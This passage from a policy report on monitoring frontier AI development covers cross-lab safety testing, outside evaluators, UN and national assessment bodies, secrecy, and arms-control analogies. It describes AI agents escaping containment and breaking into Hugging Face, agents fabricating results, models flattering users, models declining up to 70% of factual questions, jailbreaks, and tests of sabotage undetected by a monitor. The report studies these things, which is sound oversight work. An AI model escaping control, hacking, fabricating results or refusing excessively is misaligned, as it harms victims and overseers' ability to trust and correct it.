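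Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether WANO's reviews work. Better evidence comes from its American counterpart, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 the US regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little result. After the shutdown, it took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Its criticism seems to have become much more effective once the regulator had closed the plant. WANO's reviews also failed to prevent the 2011 Fukushima disaster, at a plant whose owner was a member. WANO afterwards reviewed plants more often and paid more attention to emergencies.

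### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the best-documented attempt at peer review between AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models in June and early July 2025. Each company relaxed some of its external filters to allow this. They published their results on the same day in August. Most of the tests measured how the models tended to behave, though Anthropic also tested whether they could sabotage a task without a monitoring model detecting it.

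*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the largest test, one copy of Claude played a user and invented difficult situations, and another graded the tested model's behaviour, usually with no indication of which company had made it. The scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks. Every model except o3 tended to flatter users.

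OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safety training. On tests of whether models invent facts, they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

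Both companies therefore published some results that made the other look good and some that made it look bad. This is encouraging, but neither could use its results to rank the models fairly. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic couldn't test o3-pro because the model didn't work with its software. OpenAI's human testers had developed some of their trick questions against OpenAI's own models, so they may have missed other weaknesses in Claude.

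The exercise was an incomplete peer review. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing them, but they made no visits, had no wider group to discuss the findings and scheduled no follow-up. The exercise covered only released models and did not examine computing power. There is little evidence that it changed what either company did. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the results came out, and wrote that most of Anthropic's findings matched its existing priorities. Anthropic said it had learned about its models' limitations, but expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising.

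Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped cross-testing would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica. But in the month the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of the terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding version of their mutual testing. Each would have tested the other's commercial models without keeping any of the data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, which described the talks as still under way in September. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast's account that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". The headline of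 the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, fits the podcast's account better.

Elon Musk has proposed a broader plan. In July he suggested that the leading companies hold a call about safety every few weeks and that rivals review the most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he added "three or four" Chinese companies to the proposed group and said that his competitors had not agreed (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*). His plan would cover unreleased models, which makes it much more useful for monitoring than the abandoned deal and much harder to negotiate.

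### Governments that test together

Governments have made steadier progress, though on a narrower task. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the members of an international network of AI institutes then being formed, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada, as well as the EU's AI Office. In the network's first joint test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise in 2025 tested two models in ten languages. A third tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on hacking.

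In these exercises the institutes mostly reviewed one another's methods, using the models as test material. This helps monitoring, because a government that trusts another's method can accept its results without repeating the test. The exercises don't show whether a member government supervises its own developers well.

In an OECD-style review, officials from two countries could examine how a third collects reports from AI developers, how many of its developers have reported, and how long it takes to act on an incident. This may be the easiest form of peer review to start, because the officials wouldn't need to see any models or trade secrets. It would also reveal gaps such as the lack of any federal reporting duty in the United States. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) goes much further and proposes that a network of institutes oversee audits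 and pause dangerous development, but that would take a treaty.

### Outside reviewers inside the companies

Most outside review of developers in 2026 has come from organisations that don't build frontier models and so aren't the developers' peers. One of them, METR, judges whether Anthropic's arguments are sound instead of checking them against a fixed standard, so its reviews aren't quite audits. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, and broadly agreed that the risk was low. In 2026 it publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold for automated research.

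Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will now have closer access, seeing roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes similar agreements at OpenAI. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These agreements also help OpenAI keep its promise under the White House accord, whose signatories aim to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

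The main dispute has been over control of publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised evaluators independence the month before. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The table gives the terms each company has since described.

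| Review | What the reviewers can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI test each other, 2025 | Released models, with some filters relaxed | The reviewer, after exchanging results |
| METR at Anthropic | Almost everything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | METR, but Anthropic can redact set categories |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic | Depends on the evaluator | Anthropic can comment on reports and approve them |
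| Four organisations at OpenAI | Some unreleased models, and code and training data as needed | The reviewers, but OpenAI redacts confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than those for new evaluators. Readers can give less weight to a report when its redactions are marked, but they have no way to account for a report that the company never approved and nobody outside has heard of.

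### The case for review by rivals

The case for having developers review one another rests on the premises that other developers have the expertise to find problems, that they share an interest in avoiding a disaster, and that the reviewed company can trust them with access. If all three hold, rivals should find dangers that other reviewers miss, and each developer should want to join.

The first premise is mostly true. Few outsiders have trained a frontier model or have as much computing power as a developer to test one. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of unusual situations that OpenAI had not prioritised. But Anthropic's trouble with its tools shows that a developer can know its own models well without knowing a rival's. Developers may also share blind spots, since they use similar methods and hire from one another.

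The second premise is only partly true. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, all the leading companies came under more scrutiny, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But American nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, while AI developers compete for the same customers. A developer that wants to avoid a disaster can still hope for a bad report on a competitor, because it may gain sales if the review delays the competitor's model by a month.

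Reviewers might instead go easy on each other, because each will soon be reviewed too. This problem is worse in a small group. If two reviewers are picked at random for each member of a group of 24, like the OECD's aid committee, the chance that a member you have just reviewed will help review you is 2 in 23, or about 9%. With five developers it is 2 in 4, or 50%. Musk's larger group of eight or nine companies would lower it to 25–29%, which is one good reason to include the Chinese companies.

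It isn't obvious which bias would be stronger. The published results from 2025 show little sign of either, but the stakes were low because the companies were testing models that customers already had. A review that could delay a new model's release would be a much harder test of the reviewers' impartiality.

The third premise, about access, is the weakest. Ehsan notes that a tester learns where a rival's model is strong and where its safeguards fail, and could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy by distillation. Ehsan, not the companies, gives these explanations for the failed deal, but the proposed ban on keeping data suggests that the lawyers had similar worries. Excluding unreleased models solves much of the problem for the companies, but those are the models that a monitor most wants examined.

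Liability gives companies another reason to refuse peer review. Musk said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan infers that a company which agrees to a review creates evidence that people could later use against it in court, while one that refuses has no such record. A law requiring every developer to take part would remove this disadvantage. But fear of a lawsuit would also be one of the few things forcing a company to take a rival's warning seriously.

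### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and developers often cite it as a reason for caution. The officials who enforce it are less worried about safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and that a former head said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission suspected that companies wanted an exemption to protect themselves from competition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI also sees no need for an exemption for its safety talks with the other two companies.

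Whether peer review between developers raises antitrust problems depends on what the reviewers exchange. In a 2014 policy statement, the two US antitrust agencies treated the sharing of technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to cause problems. A review that tested whether a rival's model can hack a network would be fairly close to that. But according to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on capabilities, output, the pace of development or release dates. A review of planned training runs and installed compute, which are some of the most useful indicators of a build-up, would therefore be on much less certain legal ground.

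An agreement to slow down would be riskier still. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections only partly cover it. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement of this kind. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers will probably be more careful about any meeting where rivals discuss unreleased models.

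A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, according to Asianet Newsable. The bill would protect warnings about dangerous capabilities, but it isn't clear that it would also protect an exchange of figures on chips.

### Rivals or independent reviewers

Independent reviewers avoid most of these problems. They don't sell competing models, so they gain nothing from a delay, and a company can show them an unreleased model with less fear of losing customers. That is why METR can see models that OpenAI would probably never be allowed to test. It's also much easier to add a fifth independent reviewer than a fifth frontier developer, which helps avoid relying on the same few reviewers.

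The weakness of outside evaluators is that the company they assess chooses them and often decides what they see. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival developer doesn't depend on the company for business, so it could criticize it more freely.

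Independence also doesn't make the tests better. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn anything from a test beyond the specific setting where it was run. Rival developers can help most with this because they have built many of the best private tests.

A sensible arrangement would be for developers to supply the tests and independent reviewers to run them. OpenAI could give its unpublished hacking tests to METR, which would run them on Anthropic's unreleased models and publish the results. OpenAI would never see the models, and Anthropic couldn't train them on the tests. Anthropic prefers to publish its testing materials to help many developers at once, but a published test is easier to prepare for. The reviewer would have to protect both companies' secrets and operate without funding from either.

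## Bodies that assess the evidence

A reviewer such as METR can judge whether the evidence supports one company's safety claims. Governments also need an assessment body to work out what all the developers' reports, test scores and satellite estimates show together. Such a body gathers and weighs evidence and publishes its findings, but it can't compel anyone to act on them. Proposals for these bodies often conflate three jobs: synthesising published research, testing models directly, and tracking indicators continuously. These jobs need different staff and access, and are vulnerable to different kinds of pressure.

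### Synthesis, testing and tracking

Synthesis means reading what others have published, judging how strong the evidence is, and describing where experts agree and disagree. It takes dozens of experts, mostly part-time, but doesn't require access to any model. Readers in many countries have to trust the result, so it matters who chose the experts, who employs them, and whether a government can change the text.

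Testing requires access to the models, ideally before release and with their safeguards off. It also requires secure computers and engineers whom AI companies would like to hire. A tester stays independent only as long as it can risk displeasing whoever grants that access.

Tracking is the cheapest of the three. A small team can maintain a database of data centres or incidents for years if its funding lasts and its methods stay consistent enough to show a trend. The team can work from public sources without anyone's permission, though regular reports from developers would make its figures much more accurate.

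| | Synthesis | Testing | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Published research | Models, ideally before release | Public records, ideally developers' reports too |
| Staff | Dozens of part-time experts, a secretariat | Full-time engineers and scientists | A small permanent team |
| Likely source of pressure | Governments, members' employers | Whoever grants access | Whoever pays |
| Example | UN scientific panel | UK AI Security Institute | Epoch AI |

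The three jobs would conflict if one office did them all. Suppose its testers learn under a confidentiality agreement that an unreleased model can take over well-defended networks. If the office also writes the public report on AI hacking, it must either leave out its most important finding or break the agreement. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an overview of AI safety research, treats two of the jobs separately, with "AI ecosystem monitoring" in its chapter on societal resilience and the evaluation of highly capable systems in its chapter on control.

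The jobs still depend on each other. Experts writing a synthesis have little to work with unless testers and trackers publish.

### The two international reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. About 100 experts contributed to each, and some 30 governments nominated advisers. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The secretariat for this synthesis sits inside AISI, which is a testing body.

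Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session on the second edition, at which Bengio described what had changed since 2025. He pointed to AI agents that could run for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another with less human oversight. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed that agents of this kind had broken into Hugging Face. The warning was a good result for a synthesis, but it was too general to identify which company to look at.

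The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a broader mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said it would let all countries engage on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity", according to Euronews (2026). This matters because few countries can examine frontier models themselves. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes computing power, data and talent as heavily concentrated.

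Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The members first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel must document both scientific consensus and disagreements, and be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, and the panel can issue shorter thematic briefs in the meantime.

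Two things limit the panel's usefulness for monitoring a build-up. It covers seven domains, including farming, culture and child safety, so computing power and dangerous capabilities get only part of its attention. It also covers only non-military AI, which leaves out military sites, the ones outsiders know least about.

### Testers and trackers

AISI is the best known of the government testers. It has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. Its American counterpart is CAISI.

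METR tests models, reviews companies' risk reports, and keeps a list of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' written reasoning. It gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

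Developers usually give outside evaluators access only if they can approve what the evaluators publish. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations. A nondisclosure agreement required it to send its public account of the work to OpenAI for review and approval, which METR disclosed at the top of the page so readers could take it into account.

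Epoch AI needs no such approval for its estimates of chips and data centres, because it works from public sources. Its funding can still raise doubts about its independence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built, and Epoch AI disclosed this funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the problems.

Concordia AI, a consultancy based in Beijing, runs a platform that tests released models from Chinese, American and European developers. The tests cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and Concordia publishes the results in regular reports. The platform can't test unreleased models. But officials in Beijing may be more willing to believe its findings than those of other trackers, most of which are American or European.

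### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach was the UN panel's first chance to show how it would handle a sudden event. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had compromised parts of its own systems and Hugging Face's without a human directing the individual steps.

Trackers responded by far the fastest. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects cases from the news, has an entry dated the same day, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). According to its AI-written summary, no customer data was stolen. The entry classifies the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure, a debatable label for a company that hosts AI models. The OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views. Such entries can alert readers to an incident but do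 little to explain it.

OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, each published findings on 26 August. The panel's brief followed on 21 September, 62 days after the disclosure, which is very fast for an international scientific body. The alternative was to wait for the 2027 annual report. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders gathered in New York. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports (Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*).

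The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the brief's evidence as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. These sources are not fully independent of one another, because OpenAI arranged the METR and Redwood assessment and said that it would inform OpenAI's own report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI limited that assessment to 7 to 13 July. The panel therefore probably had to rely largely on OpenAI's word for what happened inside the company before 7 July.

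Hugging Face's account is the best check on OpenAI's because Hugging Face was the victim and had no obvious reason to play down what happened. But it could see only what reached its own systems. METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together over the summer in a real system, "not a laboratory". The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more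 capable agents, which may get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

The panel also made no recommendations. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle failures, and presented their methods as options. Its most useful finding for monitoring is that a failure at one company can spread to other companies and countries, and that nobody sees enough incidents alone to recognise every new pattern. This is a strong argument for a shared record of incidents, even for readers who don't share the panel's wider worries about control.

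The brief therefore added little evidence that an expert couldn't already have found, but it was useful to governments without their own experts because it gave them an assessment of that evidence by scientists from every region. After it came out, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage further with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Better access would help the panel, but closer ties with developers would also worsen an existing dispute over its independence.

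### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

That dispute began a week after the preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel had not shown it was independent of either industry or states. They work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. They do not oppose having a panel, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

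The panel names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. It doesn't give the amounts or any conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say outsiders therefore can't rule out that someone has captured the panel, but stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies.

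Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the evidence matters more for monitoring. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet its own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, such as benchmark scores and forecasts of how fast the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling. Tucker and colleagues ask how the panel corrects for this. They also complain that it obscured disagreement, since it stated that no member endorses every point but didn't identify the disputed points.

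The panel has to rely on developers to some extent, because nobody else can measure an unreleased model without their help. But it could easily label each claim by who made the measurement: the developer, an outside tester admitted by the developer, or somebody who needed no permission. Readers could then see how much of a conclusion would still hold if the developers' figures turned out to be too favorable.

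Tucker and colleagues propose five reforms:

- a published method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions
- records of the panel's deliberations
- competing views set out openly, with a stated level of confidence in each
- full declarations of interests, with a standing committee that can make members step aside
- pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat

Publishing members' interests would go further than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members disclose theirs confidentially to a committee. The European Medicines Agency already publishes individual disclosures in a searchable database, so this wouldn't be unusual.

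The panel doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly. It comes closest in its September press release, which states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. This addresses the critics' question about whether officials filter the text, but not their questions about interests, funding or developers' evidence. The release also confirms that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies helps to coordinate the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on several UN bodies instead. The secretariat does include staff from two other UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

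Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel's September brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a problem with the model. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because agents will take harmful shortcuts when they have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They would rely on making companies legally liable, which doesn't require settling whether AI might escape human control. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the preliminary report, but approved of its statement that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment.

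This criticism is only partly fair. The press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses liability and the difficulty of proving who caused a loss. Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the panel's language is stronger. The panel wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but then described agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group. An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions. But a monitor can take the capability seriously without settling the argument about blame, because the agents did get into another company's systems.

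### Access depends on politics

A testing institute can lose its access to models overnight, whereas the UN panel can still read published research even if it loses credibility. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic had already failed to share the latest version of Mythos with the institute and had given no reason, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

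Washington soon reversed the block. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. Narayan said a recent summit between King Charles and technology executives had helped bring it about. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

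He was right to be cautious, though the United States also gains from British testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

Part of the reason is money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, so it may have even less than the think tank IFP's figure of $15 million a year. AISI has about £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Britain therefore spends six to nine times as much as the United States on testing models built mostly by American companies. The gap may change. A bill in the House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million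 a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Britain has promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI's lack of authority is harder to fix than its budget. Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, but no federal agency or developer has to listen to them. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. At the start of May the centre released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites in a letter. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing such assessments. It can still inform its own government, but it is of almost no use to anyone else trying to follow a build-up.

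AISI has no regulatory powers either. Its influence comes from publishing, from working with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and from developers who want to fix what it finds. An institute that depends on goodwill can partly protect itself by also testing released models. Those tests come later, but governments cannot easily prevent them.

### A climate panel, a nuclear agency or an observatory

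Designers of new AI bodies usually start from the IPCC or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IPCC, which has assessed published climate research since 1988, is the obvious model for the UN panel. Its assessments take six or seven years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. This process makes the summaries slow and sometimes cautious, but a government that has approved every sentence finds it hard to dismiss the result. Governments have no such role in the UN panel, which makes it much faster but also easier for them to ignore. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, framed the choice as a balance between rigour and legitimacy.

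The analogy with the IPCC is weakest on data. The IPCC relies on climate measurements made by others. When it was founded, scientists on Mauna Loa in Hawaii had already been recording carbon dioxide for 30 years, and anyone could check their figures. For AI, companies hold many of the most important measurements and choose which to release. A synthesis of what they publish will have the same gaps as the published data, however good its authors are.

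The IAEA, by contrast, takes its own measurements. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) presents the agency's history as encouraging. In 1953, any arrangement seemed impossible because nuclear capability was concentrated in two rival powers. By 1957 the agency was operating, because the United States and the Soviet Union had decided it was better for each to see what the other was doing.

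This shows that rivals can change their minds quickly, but it overstates what the two sides agreed to reveal to each other. The IAEA has never inspected the American or Russian arsenals. It mostly inspects countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. A similar AI agency would be better at checking countries without frontier developers than at checking the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are.

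A third model is the Global AI Observatory, which Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed in 2023. It would inform regulators but would not regulate AI itself. It would keep a standard database of incidents, a register of the most important AI systems, and shared figures on spending, location and uses. It would also run working groups on AI's effects, help governments draft laws, and publish an annual report.

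The database, the register and the figures are all forms of tracking, which no well-funded international body exists to do. They would also give the UN panel better material to synthesise. An observatory set up today could drop the annual report, which would duplicate the panel's. It should probably drop the legal help too, because a government that dislikes the advice may start to distrust the figures.

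On 13 October 2026, according to CNA, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and to keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and they argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. The registry would fall within the work of assessing evidence, but standards that bind companies would go beyond it.

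Bengio signed, as did fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. This is awkward for the UN panel because one of its co-chairs is campaigning for a particular policy three weeks after the panel declined to recommend any. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and are free to do this, but it gives critics another reason to ask for declarations of interests. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not sign and argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of rogue systems.

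President Trump has rejected calls for a coordinated global approach, so binding containment standards are unlikely soon. An incident registry could still start without the US government. METR and the OECD already keep lists of incidents, and a victim outside the United States could report a breach without waiting for the American developer to disclose it.

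## What secrecy rules out and how to report despite it

An incident registry or an observatory can work only with what developers and governments are willing to share. Some of the information they withhold would cause damage if released, while some would only be embarrassing. Monitors need to know why a developer is keeping something secret, because the reason determines whether rounding a figure, delaying publication or having someone read the information in confidence would solve the problem.

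### Four reasons for secrecy

The most familiar reason for secrecy is commercial advantage. A rival that knows when a training run will finish can time its own release to come first. Most secrets of this kind lose their value quickly. A planned release date, for example, is of no use to anyone once the model is out. Developers can therefore usually protect these secrets by delaying a report, rounding its figures or submitting it confidentially to a government. The main exception is a training method, which rivals could use for years.

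Security is a longer-lasting concern. A thief who copies a model's weights, or parameters, gets the model without paying to train it. Developers therefore have good reason to hide which machines hold the weights, who can reach them and how the network is protected. Hiding the building achieves little, because satellites can photograph it. Delaying publication doesn't help much either, since the same defences may still be in use a year later. An outside specialist could instead inspect the defences and publish only whether they meet a stated standard.

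Some findings would help an attacker, such as a record of how a model took over a network during a test. Evaluators can publish the success rate and the test conditions, and send the method only to people who can fix the weakness. The details become much less dangerous once it is fixed. A biological finding may have no fix, so its details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

Military secrecy is the hardest kind to work around, because the armed forces are hiding the information from the same foreign governments that want it. Few governments would let a foreign reviewer see what their armed forces are training, whatever the reviewer promised. A government could still include military chips in a national total without giving the military share. If it won't, it could at least state that the total excludes them, so that nobody mistakes it for a complete figure.

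A developer can also withhold information for one reason and give another, for example by citing security to hide a disappointing test result. A reporting form should therefore ask for a reason for every field left blank, so that a reviewer can challenge that reason.

### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Openness can be dangerous even for a state that is telling the truth. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is very expensive. Their argument has four main premises:

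- Both sides would be better off with a limit than with an arms race or a war.
- A state will be tempted to break the limit if it can probably do so unseen.
- Observation from outside is often too weak to remove that temptation.
- Inspectors also learn other useful things, and their government can't credibly promise not to exploit them.

An agreement that depends on inspections is then possible only if some level of openness satisfies both sides:

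least openness that deters cheating ≤ agreed openness ≤ most openness that is safe

Suppose inspections deter cheating only if they have at least a 60% chance of detecting it. If any inspection with more than a 50% chance would also reveal how to attack the inspected country, no level of openness is both safe and enough to deter cheating. If the two sides can redesign inspections to stay safe up to a 70% chance of detection, any level from 60% to 70% works. If spies and satellites already provide a 60% chance, inspections are unnecessary.

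Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could follow construction through spies and newspapers. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

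Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though, by 1996, it had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. People monitoring AI developers could make the same mistake. A Chinese developer that refuses to report its chips may be concealing a build-up, or it may just fear sanctions.

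The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in the 1980s when negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

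These cases support the argument well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the problem arose in some very important races, but not that it was the main obstacle throughout.

### Does the argument fit AI?

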